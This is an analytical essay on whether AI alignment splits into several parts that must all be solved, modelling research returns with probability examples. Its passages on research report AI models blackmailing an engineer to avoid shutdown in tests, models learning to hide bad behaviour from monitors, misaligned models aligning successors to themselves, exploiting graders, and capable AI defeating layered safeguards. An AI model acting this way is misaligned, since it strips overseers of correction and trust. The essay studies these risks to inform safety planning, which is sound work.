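The model also gives a reason to persist. If hard problems are slow but solvable, the solver never stops inventing new approaches, even when nobody would start on a problem known to be hard. After enough failures, the best explanation is that every approach so far was flawed. That isn't evidence about the problem's difficulty, so the estimate of difficulty drifts back to its initial value. If hard problems are impossible, the solver stops after a limited number of new approaches.

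Wu's approaches are alternative routes to one solution, whereas alignment's parts may all be necessary. But if the parts share a difficulty, as Wu's approaches do, the same reasoning applies. A team that gave up on an approach to one part should reconsider it when other parts turn out to be hard, since the approach may have been better than it looked.

### Solutions that clash and solutions that cover several parts

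When parts are linked, multiplying their probabilities can also overestimate the chance that all of them work. A random whole number has a 50% chance of being even and a 50% chance of being odd, but no chance of being both. If each of five solutions has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work together can be anything from 50% to 90%, depending on how their failures overlap. It is 59% if the failures are independent. If each solution has an 80% chance, the lower limit is zero, so a developer could have five promising solutions with no chance of all working together.

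The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of solutions. Five solutions form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. If each pair has an independent 5% chance of being incompatible, five solutions all fit together about 60% of the time, and ten only about 10% of the time. Making the solutions work in one system is therefore another necessary part of the problem, and it gets harder as the number of solutions grows.

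A table can keep track of this, with a column for each safety problem, a row for each proposed measure, and the chance that the measure solves the problem in each cell. Suppose there are five problems, each with its own specialised measure that has a 50% chance of working. A developer can add a second specialised measure for every problem, or one general measure that has a 50% chance of solving all five and otherwise solves none. Either way, each problem ends up with a 75% chance of being solved. The chance of solving all five is 24% with the specialised measures and 52% with the general measure, because the general measure solves all five at once when it works.

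The table can also help with problems nobody has thought of yet. Researchers can pick a known problem, ignore the measures designed for it, and see how well the others address it. If measures often solve problems they were not designed for, they may also solve some that are missing from the table.

### Whether progress in one area carries over

Experiments on language models give some evidence about these links. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. Although the training had nothing to do with conversation, the model later said, among other things, that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training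 examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

One narrow change shifted many behaviours, which suggests that they share a cause inside the model. But the change made those behaviours worse, and improvements may not spread as easily.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to repair a model's misbehaviour in tests that place it in fictional dilemmas where it can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think much of this misbehaviour arose because older safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what its original training text suggested an AI would do. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models process),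 and averaged its misbehaviour over three such tests.

| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

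The last kind of data looks least like the tests, since the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on it worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a separate automated audit, although its training was not aimed at the problems the audit measured. Training on near-copies had not reduced misalignment on the audit's measures.

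Training on the near-copies made the test results look better without making the model much safer elsewhere, so it weakened the researchers' ability to detect misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason. If fixing bad behaviour and detecting it are both necessary parts of the problem, progress on the first made the second harder.

In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning, and the effects of the different kinds of training added up. The researchers don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards, so at least one important failure seems to need a separate solution.

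Seven months later another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* presents the methods that generalised best out of many variants. Even for those methods, success depended on details, and misbehaviour went back up to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution. Methods that cover several problems exist, but finding them takes work, and the typical method may fix only what it targets.

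Lindsey also writes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This could make several parts harder at once, because catching bad behaviour in training, monitoring models in use and investigating incidents afterwards all depend partly on reading that reasoning.

Repairs can also carry over to new settings within one kind of failure. In work by Chen and colleagues, the best methods devised by AI agents still worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations designed to provoke the failure, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents worked on one failure at a time, so the results don't show whether a repair for deception also reduces sycophancy, or whether ten separate repairs can coexist in one model.

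These experiments test whether one training method changes several behaviours in the same model, not how hard a research problem is. If one method does change several behaviours, a planner can reasonably count them as one part. Even if it doesn't, the parts may still share a difficulty. For example, two problems could need entirely different solutions, but both could take decades because experiments on small models teach researchers little about large ones.

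The experiments also cover only failures that researchers can already provoke and score. Checking the work of an AI that knows more than its overseers is a different kind of problem, and progress on blackmail tests is weak evidence of how long it will take to solve. Research histories would provide better evidence about shared difficulty. If the alignment problems that took more effort than researchers expected tended to belong to the same approaches and periods, that would suggest a common cause.

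## Does alignment consist of several problems that must all be solved?

How long returns to alignment research keep increasing depends largely on how many parts of the problem must be solved, and people disagree about the number. One proposal divides the problem into two parts, another into three pillars, and a third lists sixteen conditions. Some researchers think a single problem accounts for most of the difficulty.

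### Three tests for a list of parts

A list of parts describes a conjunctive problem only if it meets three conditions. Each part must be necessary, so that leaving it unsolved means failure even if people solve all the others. Each part must need its own work, because two parts with the same solution count as one. The parts must be sufficient together, so that solving them all solves the whole problem.

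If a car won't start, a list of the problems that must all be solved to start it should not include the headlights, because they aren't necessary for starting. Listing the battery's charge and the starter motor's power supply separately counts the same work twice, because charging the battery provides both. A list with only the battery and the fuel is not sufficient, because the starter motor may be broken.

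Even modest doubts about necessity change the returns. Suppose each of *n* parts has a chance *s* of needing no work at all, and otherwise has a log-uniform difficulty between *a* and *b*. The success curve for one part becomes *s* + (1 − *s*) × *F*(*u*). Under an even split, the gain per researcher-year then rises at first only if

*s* < (*n* − 1) / (*n* − 1 + ln(*b*/*a*))

With difficulties between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, the limits are as follows.

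| Number of parts | Returns never increase if each part's chance of needing no work is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 49% |

Early effort is unlikely to solve several parts at once. If it succeeds, that is probably because only one part needed work, in which case returns diminish as they would for a single problem.

Leaving a subproblem off the list makes success look too likely, but it may not change the shape of the returns. If research can't affect the missing subproblem, that subproblem acts like a fixed chance that alignment is impossible and doesn't move the turning point. Many of the conditions people attach to alignment, such as a careful government or a patient board of directors, are like this. They reduce the value of every researcher-year by the same proportion, so they don't create increasing returns.

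### Outer and inner alignment

The best-known division comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Programmers train an AI system by choosing a loss function, which scores its behaviour, and letting an algorithm adjust the system until it scores well. The trained system may itself search through possible plans for ones that do well by some objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer. They loosely compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced brains that pursue other things, so some people decide not to have children.

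Alignment requires closing two gaps. Outer alignment closes the gap between the loss function and what the programmers want, and inner alignment closes the one between the loss function and the objective that the trained system actually pursues.

One of their examples is an AI agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The reward is correct, because the programmers want the agent to reach doors. But an agent that seeks red things would do equally well in training. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, that agent would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

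Hubinger and colleagues say that both outer and inner alignment are necessary only if people can't reliably prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. Suppose outer alignment is certainly necessary, both problems have difficulties between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and researchers split their effort evenly between them. Returns then increase at first only if the chance that inner alignment is unnecessary is below about 18%. If that chance is 50%, returns diminish throughout, and 2,000 researcher-years give a 37.5% chance of success, compared with 25% if inner alignment were certainly necessary.

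Solving both problems would give a mesa-optimizer the goal its programmers intended. That would not be enough for safety, because the system could still cause a disaster through incompetence, and the programmers may have intended something bad.

It is also unclear whether the two parts need separate work. In an informal quiz of more than ten full-time alignment researchers, most classed an imagined failure as outer misalignment, but almost all classed the same failure as inner misalignment when it was described in more detail. If experts can't consistently assign a failure to one part or the other, a planner will find it hard to say how much effort each has received.

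A comment on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes keeping both terms by defining outer misalignment as a catastrophe caused by bad feedback during training, and inner misalignment as one that would happen however good the feedback was. People have to avoid both, but the commenter adds that the solutions needn't divide into the same two categories. One method might prevent several kinds of failure, so listing the ways to fail doesn't settle which research tasks are needed.

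### Turner's case against the split

Alex Turner thinks neither part is necessary. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he describes the usual strategy as writing an objective that captures what people want very precisely, training the AI on it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. He suspects that writing such an objective is harder than the whole alignment problem, and that making an AI care only about that objective may also be harder.

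Turner imagines people who want an AI to make diamonds. If they train it to care about how highly a grader rates its plans, it will care about ratings instead of diamonds and look for plans that fool the grader. He is 95% confident that any such grader will have errors the AI can exploit. Nobody has found a safe objective of this kind for protecting people, making diamonds, or even copying one strawberry and then stopping. Simple goals have proved as hard to grade as complicated ones, so he blames the grading approach rather than the complexity of human values.

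Turner bases his argument against inner alignment on how human values form. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to stimulate his brain's reward system, although that system helped form his loyalty to his friends. He fails the standard of inner alignment, yet all known human values arose in this way. Turner counts this as modest evidence, enough to roughly double the odds against splitting alignment into inner and outer problems.

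Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs first rewards it for lifting its front paws, without valuing lifted paws for their own sake. Turner thinks one hard problem remains, which is to predict and control how training shapes an AI's thinking, and so how the AI behaves in new situations.

If he is right, people have mistaken a conjunctive plan for a conjunctive problem, which could make success much less likely. Suppose alignment is one problem that would take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve, but the field instead pursues two independent parts that are each ten times as hard. With 10,000 researcher-years, the chance of success is 18% instead of 75%. Getting back to 75% would take about 58 times as much effort.

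Some people would divide the problem despite the drawbacks, because researchers can work on well-defined parts using the habits and institutions of established fields, such as mathematics, whereas a confused problem is hard to share out. In the example, though, the division would have to attract 58 times as much useful work, which better organisation seems unlikely to achieve.

Paul Christiano had already limited the claim in an interview that Turner quotes. He uses "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" mostly for a particular two-step plan, and he doubts that anyone can point to one piece of a system as outer and another as inner. He also told Turner that the reward needn't capture human wishes exactly, as long as the AI can't predict where the reward and those wishes will differ in the situations it can reach.

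Hubinger has conceded more. In a passage Turner cites, he says the biggest mistake in the terminology is to presume that the way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes it. His looser version requires only that the AI end up with the goal the reward was meant to describe, such as reaching gold coins, even if a clever AI could have fooled the reward process. Turner objects much less to this version.

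One reader accepted that training only indirectly determines what an AI wants, but concluded that this makes alignment harder because people have less control over the result than they thought. Turner's argument doesn't rule this out. He offers no method to replace the split, and he still expects alignment to be difficult. His case against the claim that alignment has two parts that must both be solved is fairly strong, but it isn't evidence that the one remaining problem is easy.

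### Hubinger's newer version

By late 2025 Hubinger was defining both parts without mentioning a loss function. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* defines outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check.

This version avoids most of Turner's criticism, but he would still question how necessary the outer part is. He expects early and middle training to shape an AI's values most. He argues that an AI far smarter than its overseers could prevent further training from changing it, so the quality of their feedback would hardly matter by then.

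Hubinger thinks that the hard version of each part has yet to appear. People can still check what models do, and the misaligned ones so far have been easy to catch, because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. In early 2024 he listed three ways in which inner alignment could become a catastrophic problem, with a probability for each:

| Threat | His estimate in early 2024 |
|---|---|
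| Training on text alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% |
| Later training accidentally selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% |
| Training on long tasks in the real world rewards seeking power and resources | 20–25% |

Hubinger has since lowered his probability for the first threat to 1–5%, and he remains most worried about the last. The threats are conjunctive because people have to avoid all three, but his figures suggest that each may never need a solution. With three parts, returns never increase if each part's chance of needing no work is above 18%. Hubinger's probabilities may already allow for some work on each threat, so the chance that a threat needs none is uncertain, but it would have to be far lower than his figures suggest for returns to increase.

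The essay also lists nine kinds of research that Hubinger wants to see, including tools for looking inside models, deliberately misaligned models to practise on, and ways for people to oversee work they can't understand alone. These are approaches to two problems, and several can partly replace one another. Hubinger calls one of them, limiting the damage a misaligned model can do, a second layer of defence in case the others aren't ready. Another is to automate the rest. Treating the nine as independent parts that must all be solved would make success look much less likely. With 10,000 researcher-years, the chance of success in the standing illustration is 46% for two independent parts and 0.24% for nine.

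Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks current strategies are enough, replied in the comments that each aligned model can help to align a slightly smarter successor. Alignment would then have a different set of subproblems, one for each generation of models. Hubinger agrees that this is the main plan, but fears that a misaligned model doing safety research could align its successor to itself. In that case, every handover would have to go well. If there were ten handovers, each with an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten go well would be about 60%.

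Garriga-Alonso expects that people can fail many times and learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge falls. If so, no single handover is necessary and the chain is not conjunctive. He cites an experiment in which people working with an AI model outperformed either alone. Another commenter thought the collaboration worked only because people and AI had complementary skills at the time, which could stop being true once AI is better at everything.

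The commenters also disagreed about whether handovers will get harder. Hubinger argues that AI ability is growing exponentially, so the gap between successive models widens. One critic replied that on scales based on how often one model beats another, progress looks roughly linear and the gap stays constant. If the critic is right, success at several handovers is better evidence about the next.

### Sixteen things that have to go right

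Soares gives a much longer list of what humanity needs to survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He groups the conditions under three headings and doesn't claim that the list is complete.

| Where | What has to go right |
|---|---|
| The world | Some way of using early AGI would prevent disaster; a leading organisation knows it and accepts it; that organisation has enough time; no government wrecks the effort |
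| Technical research | People work on alignment as a central part of building AGI; they foresee every lethal problem in time; they work productively; their work adds up without needing too many years in sequence; they do much of it before there is an AGI to study, or the world waits |
| The organisation that builds AGI | Its team cares about alignment in the right way; its managers can tell real solutions from false ones; staff notice warning signs; those staff have enough influence; the team doesn't split; it doesn't leak its technology; it doesn't leak its insights |

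Soares wrote the list because people thought he saw disaster as a small target that humanity would somehow hit. He believes the reverse, and calls ruin disjunctive, meaning that any one of many failures is enough to cause it. Equivalently, success is conjunctive, because it requires avoiding all of those failures. If success requires sixteen independent conditions, each 87% likely to hold, the chance of ruin is about 90%.

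He does put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, but he doesn't get that figure by multiplying the conditions' probabilities. He thinks the conditions depend on one another, mainly through humanity's competence, which he judges to be low from events such as the American government's response to Covid-19. He therefore accepts that adding items to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. His pessimism rests much more on that judgement than on the list having sixteen items.

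The conditions are not all strictly necessary, either. Soares allows that a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team or poor international cooperation, and that a working copy of a human brain in software might arrive before AGI and change the problem. A commenter objected that he had left out the premise that an early misaligned AI would certainly defeat humanity. If people could contain one, they could survive the failure of any condition on the list. The reply was that human scientific ability is an accident of evolution, and machines may overtake it quickly, as the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed human Go players after about 72 hours of playing against itself.

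Research effort can achieve at most the middle row of the table, whose five items describe how a research field has to work. Only one of them, the requirement to foresee every lethal problem, refers to technical parts, and Soares doesn't say how many parts there are. His list therefore gives no reason to expect a sixteen-part success curve for research.

For a research funder, the other two rows multiply the value of the work by a fixed amount. A donor who can pay for either research or better institutions faces a conjunctive problem with two parts. If research has a 30% chance of success and institutions have a 20% chance of using it well, the overall chance is 6%. Raising the chance of research success by ten points brings the overall chance to 8%, while raising the chance of good use by ten points brings it to 9%.

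Soares also observes that technical people know their own field is doing badly but imagine that policy is going well, while the reverse is true of policy people. Suppose each group gives itself a 30% chance of success and the other group 90%. Both would expect a 27% chance of overall success, but if each is right about itself, the real chance is 9%.

### Pillars that can partly replace one another

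A three-pillars model, loosely inspired by a conversation with Soares, groups the requirements similarly but combines them differently. The pillars are technical alignment, safety-conscious decisions about whether to release a system, and coordination among those who could release one. Success takes 100 points in total, which can come almost equally from all three pillars, or as 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. Each pillar needs at least a small score, since even a cheap and simple solution is useless if developers don't adopt it.

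Three imagined cases illustrate the trade-offs. In one, researchers find a complete solution that any laboratory can apply, and things go well despite fierce competition and poor leadership. In another, the American and Chinese governments both understand the danger and hold back for fifty years until someone solves the technical problem. In the third, Google DeepMind has almost aligned its system when it hears, wrongly, that Microsoft is about to release one, so it releases its own too early.

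This structure is much easier to satisfy than a conjunction. Suppose each pillar is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100, independently of the others. The chance that the scores add up to at least 100, with at least 5 on each pillar, is 76%. If each pillar had to reach 34, the chance would be 29%.

The value of technical work then depends on how well the institutions are likely to do. In the next table, each of the other two pillars is equally likely to have any score within a range. The table omits the small minimum on each pillar.

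| Technical score | Chance of success if the others each score 0–50 | Chance of success if the others each score 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 72% |
| 50 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 75 | 87.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

With weak institutions, each technical point is worth more than the last until the score reaches 50, while with stronger institutions the first points are worth most. The increasing returns come from a threshold on the total, not from multiplying chances. If each point takes more research than the one before, returns to effort begin to diminish sooner than returns to points.

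Progress on one pillar can also make another easier. If researchers could reliably tell what an AI was thinking, a developer could easily see whether a system was safe to release, so a technical advance worth 60 points might add nearly 60 more on the institutional pillar. In that case, treating institutions as a fixed multiplier undervalues research, because research also contributes to institutional success.

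The model assumes that releasing a misaligned AGI means certain doom. A commenter who expects slower progress suggested that earlier AI systems could delay or hasten the moment when humanity needs its 100 points. Both the score and the deadline would then be uncertain, and work that delays the deadline would have value even if it added no points.

### When success at one level doesn't carry over to the next

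*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, by Gerrit Großmann, divides the problem into levels. People have to decide what an AI should be aligned with, build a system that meets that target, and avoid harm when many systems interact with each other and with society. Großmann argues that success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next, so people have to establish alignment again at each level.

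He cites an experiment in which AI models trained to follow Claude's constitution worked in groups. The groups met business goals better than single models but scored worse on ethics. In other work, conformity drove a population of agents to the position opposite their individual defaults. He acknowledges that none of these studies first showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned, so they are weaker evidence than a case in which agents shown to be aligned failed as a group.

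Researchers can mostly work on the levels separately. It is less clear that every level must be solved, since a resilient society might tolerate some misaligned systems. Großmann replies that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and that they can spread. Solving every level on the list would never be enough, because groups of AI systems also interact with institutions, which adapt in turn. He therefore rejects the idea that alignment work can be finished, which he finds in MIRI's call to halt AI development until alignment is solved.

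His claim that nobody can guarantee alignment rests on mathematical results showing that no general procedure can certify every system in every situation. A particular system could still behave well, so a planner shouldn't take the claim to mean that the chance of success is zero.

If alignment work never ends, the threshold model doesn't fit, and the relevant quantity is the risk that remains each year. Surviving fifty years requires surviving every one of them, so the years themselves are conjunctive. For example, 1,000 researchers might keep the yearly risk of catastrophe at 2%, and doubling their number might halve it.

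| Researchers at work each year | Yearly risk | Chance of fifty years without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 4% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 61% |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 78% |

Each additional researcher raises the chance of getting through the whole period by more than the last until that chance reaches about 13.5%, and by less after that. Continuing work can therefore have increasing returns even if the problem isn't divided into technical parts, but again only while success is unlikely.

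Some of the risk could be reduced only by measures other than alignment research, which limits what funding that research can achieve. Großmann wants more money to go to monitoring AI's effects on society, making institutions more resilient and holding those who deploy AI accountable. He also thinks that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay these measures.

### One problem that carries most of the difficulty

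Soares lists many conditions, but he doesn't think the technical ones are equally hard. He expects working out how to aim an AGI at anything to be much harder than deciding where to aim it. In an essay on what he calls a central alignment problem, he argues that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will.

He expects that an AI will eventually become able to master fields far from its training, as humans did and chimpanzees did not. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so abilities that work in one field tend to work in others. Nothing comparable pushes the AI's goals towards those of its makers. If developers had trained a system to accept being shut down and to answer moral questions well, it would keep its skills after the change but lose that good behaviour.

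Soares places this problem upstream of two others, directing an AGI towards a chosen objective and keeping it cautious and willing to be switched off. Solving it is plausibly necessary, since he thinks every workable plan will have to deal with it. It would not be sufficient, because the two downstream problems and all the institutional conditions would remain. Soares therefore sees alignment as a conjunctive problem with one dominant part.

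Soares considers this part an ordinary scientific problem of the kind humanity has solved before, but he is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody is working on it. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he goes through other researchers' proposals to explain why he thinks so.

If he is right, the field is close to the start of the curve for the part that matters most. Suppose researchers have done 3,600 researcher-years of alignment work, the lowest of Dearnaley's estimates, and only 1% of it has gone to the hard part. Suppose also that the hard part and the rest are independent, and that each takes between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve. Then there is a 64% chance that the rest is already solved, a 14% chance that the hard part is, and a 9% chance that both are. One more researcher-year on the hard part raises the chance that both are solved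 by about 0.19 percentage points, roughly 450 times as much as one more on the rest.

The advice holds even if Soares is probably wrong. A planner who gives Soares a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise thinks the hard part is unnecessary, should still expect a researcher-year on the hard part to add about seven times as much. This assumes that extra people would know what to do. If the work needs a new idea, or many years of research that can't be done in parallel, as Soares believes, the advantage is much smaller.

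He offers little that could test his view in advance. He doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and he admits it is inconvenient that sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late. A real technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could AI passing certain levels of ability without the sudden change he predicts, though he can't say exactly which levels.

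The competing lists agree more than they seem to. Hubinger's inner alignment, Turner's single remaining problem and Soares's central one all concern how an AI trained in some situations will behave in very different ones, though the three disagree about how hard that problem is. Whether overseeing smarter systems is a second part is disputed, because Turner doubts that grading must be perfect. Most of the lists therefore share one or two broad technical parts. With so few parts, the field is already well past the turning point in the standing illustration. Work on the hard part could still be unusually valuable if that part is neglected, but that would be a reason to move effort between parts, not evidence that returns to the field as a whole are increasing.

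## Alternative routes, layered safeguards and partial success

In a strictly conjunctive problem, one unsolved part makes every other solution worthless. Alignment may not be strictly conjunctive. There may be several routes to solving a part, safeguards may contain the damage from an unsolved part, and solving only some of the parts may still prevent some harm. But alternative routes and safeguards help much less when a single cause can defeat several of them at once.

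### Several routes to each part

Suppose a problem has three necessary parts and three possible routes to each, and every route has an independent 40% chance of working. If researchers try only one route per part, the chance of solving all three parts is 0.4³, or about 6%. If they try all nine routes, a part stays unsolved only when all three of its routes fail, which happens about 22% of the time. The chance of solving all three parts is then 0.784³, or about 48%.

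Three companies could also do the same nine pieces of work separately, each trying one route to every part and keeping its results secret. Each company has a 6.4% chance of solving the whole problem, and the chance that at least one does is 18%. A company that solves only two parts fails overall, even if a rival has solved the third. It would take ten such companies, trying thirty routes in total, to match the 48% chance from nine shared routes.

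The difference grows with the number of parts. With ten parts, six shared routes to each part give a 62% chance of overall success. It would take more than 9,000 companies that share nothing to reach the same chance.

Reliability engineers have a general version of this result, which they credit to Barlow and Proschan. It covers any system in which repairing a component never makes things worse and every component matters in at least some circumstances. Griffith states it as an inequality:

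φ(*x* ∨ *y*) ≥ φ(*x*) ∨ φ(*y*)

Here *x* and *y* list which components work in each of two complete sets, φ is 1 if the system runs and 0 if it doesn't, and ∨ takes the better of two values. The left side describes one system in which each component has its own spare, and the right side describes two whole systems, one a spare for the other. If either whole system would run, the system with pooled components would too, because it has all of that system's working components and perhaps some more.

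The inequality holds for every pattern of failures, regardless of how likely the failures are or whether they are linked. But it requires that any working solution to one part can be combined with any working solution to another. Engineers design spare components to fit together, but alignment solutions may not, for example if one company's training method changes a model in ways that break another company's monitoring tool.

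Sharing can still help when solutions often clash. If there is a 50% chance that solutions from different companies can't be combined at all, sharing gives the three companies a 33% chance of success, compared with 18% if they keep their results secret. They could also agree on a common standard that makes all their solutions compatible, although this might make each solution harder to find. In the example, the standard is worth having unless it lowers each route's chance of success from 40% to below about 32%.

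Adding routes evenly to all three parts raises the chance of success from 6% with one route each to 26% with two, 48% with three, 66% with four and 78% with five. The gain from each extra set of routes grows until the third and then shrinks, much as it does for parts with a constant success rate. Researchers will usually try the most promising routes first, though, so returns diminish sooner. If each part's routes have chances of 40%, 20% and 10%, the overall chance is 6% after the first set, 14% after the second and 18% after the third, so the third set adds less than the second.

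A field can drop a weak route at little risk when other routes serve the same part, but it should not leave any part with only one weak route. Suppose a problem has three parts that must all be solved, and each route has an independent 40% chance of working. If two of the parts have three routes each and the last has one, the chance of success is 25%. A second route to the last part would add 15 percentage points, while a fourth route to one of the others would add less than three.

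### Routes that fail for the same reason

Routes to solving the same part often rest on the same assumption. For example, several ways of catching a deceptive model might all depend on reading its written reasoning, and all stop working if models no longer write it out. The next table keeps each route's average chance of success at 40%, but sets it to 70% when conditions are easy and 10% when they are hard, with both equally likely.

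| Which routes share the same conditions | One route per part | Three separate companies | All nine routes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 18% | 48% |
| Routes to the same part | 6% | 15% | 24% |
| All nine | 17% | 36% | 47% |

When the three routes to a part share conditions, they tend to fail together, so having three helps much less and the chance of success here is halved. When all nine routes share conditions, the parts also tend to succeed together, which makes up for almost all of the loss. Funders should choose routes to each part that would fail for different reasons, even if some look slightly less promising.

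### Safeguards that fail only together

Safeguards that act one after another offer a different kind of second chance, because a disaster happens only if all of them fail. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) apply this idea to every threat to human survival, from asteroids to engineered viruses, and distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild if it does.

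The probability *p* that a particular risk causes human extinction is then

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then gets past the response, and *e* the probability that it finally gets past humanity's resilience. Because these multiply, halving any one of them halves *p*. Suppose *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 5%, so that *p* is 0.1%. Halving any of the three brings *p* down to 0.05%.

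Equal cuts in percentage points, by contrast, have different effects. Five points off *e* would remove the risk entirely, five points off *c* would halve it, and five points off *g* would reduce it by a quarter. Cotton-Barratt et al. therefore advise planners to compare how many times a given budget could halve each probability. Spending on a layer that almost always fails may be a mistake. If a large asteroid has already caused a catastrophe, it will very probably become global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand or securing food supplies for afterwards.

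They conclude that it is usually best to invest heavily in all three layers, but only if the total budget is fairly large. Suppose the first halving of the risk costs 100 units of money through prevention, 300 through response and 500 through resilience, and each further halving through the same layer costs twice as much as the last. With 300 units, a planner should spend everything on prevention, which would cut the risk to 1/4 of its original level. With 1,500 units, spending everything on prevention would cut it to 1/16, while spending 700 on prevention, 300 on response and 500 on resilience would cut it to 1/32.

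Unlike necessary parts, layers give returns from the start, since a working layer is useful even if the others are poor. If each halving of the risk takes the same effort, a 40% risk falls to 20%, then 10%, then 5%, and each step is worth half as much as the one before. A layer is most useful when the others are poor, whereas a solution to one necessary part is most useful when the other parts are nearly solved.

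### Two lines of defence against misaligned models

AI companies plan to use layers too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals. In case that fails, they also monitor the model and restrict what it can access, as a company would with an employee who might be a spy.

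Each line of defence has its own necessary parts. Suppose training succeeds only if researchers solve two problems, each with a 60% chance. The safeguards work only if the monitoring detects bad behaviour, the restrictions hold and people act on the alarms, each with a 70% chance. If all five are independent, training has a 36% chance of success, the safeguards have a 34% chance, and the chance that at least one line succeeds is 58%. If all five were necessary, the overall chance of success would be 12%.

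Some versions of the plan would make the two lines of defence interfere with each other. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers train a model to avoid setting off the monitor, the model may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The first line would then look stronger while the second became weaker. They also want one team to build the safeguards and another to attack them as a test, because a single team would have the same blind spots in both jobs.

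A good second line of defense would make some of the conditions on Soares's list less necessary, but Shah and colleagues don't intend their approach to work for arbitrarily capable systems. They expect AI abilities to grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and do more research, which would let them test the approach at each stage and fix what fails. They leave the problems of far more powerful systems for later.

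### One cause that defeats every layer

Three layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once 0.1% of the time only if their failures are independent. The probabilities in Cotton-Barratt's formula are conditional, so *g* applies only to catastrophes that prevention has failed to stop, and these are likely to be the hardest to stop.

With AI, the clearest common cause is the system's own ability. For example, one misaligned system in ten might be capable enough to get past any given layer 91% of the time, while the other nine get past it only 1% of the time. Each layer would still fail 10% of the time on average, and testing the layers one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. But all three layers would fail together 7.5% of the time, 75 times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would reduce the risk only to 6.9%, whereas halving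 the share of very capable systems would cut the risk in half.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors treat an opponent that deliberately tries to kill everyone as a special class of risk, because it can anticipate people's plans to survive. Their example is an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Unlike a flood, a misaligned AI might look for the weakest point in the safeguards against it.

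Shah and colleagues acknowledge that supervision gets harder as the gap between an AI and its overseers widens, but they also say monitoring should improve as AI does. However, if the monitors are trained similarly to the systems they watch, any flaw they share with those systems would be another common cause of failure.

Accidents can also disable several layers at once. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. Separate routes for taxiing and taking off would normally have prevented the collision, but a terrorist attack on another airport had diverted extra planes to this one, and it was too congested to keep the routes separate. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors use the case to argue for reducing the underlying conditions that weaken several defences at once, such as wars that make international cooperation harder. They did not model links between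 layers, but they note that strengthening one can weaken another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

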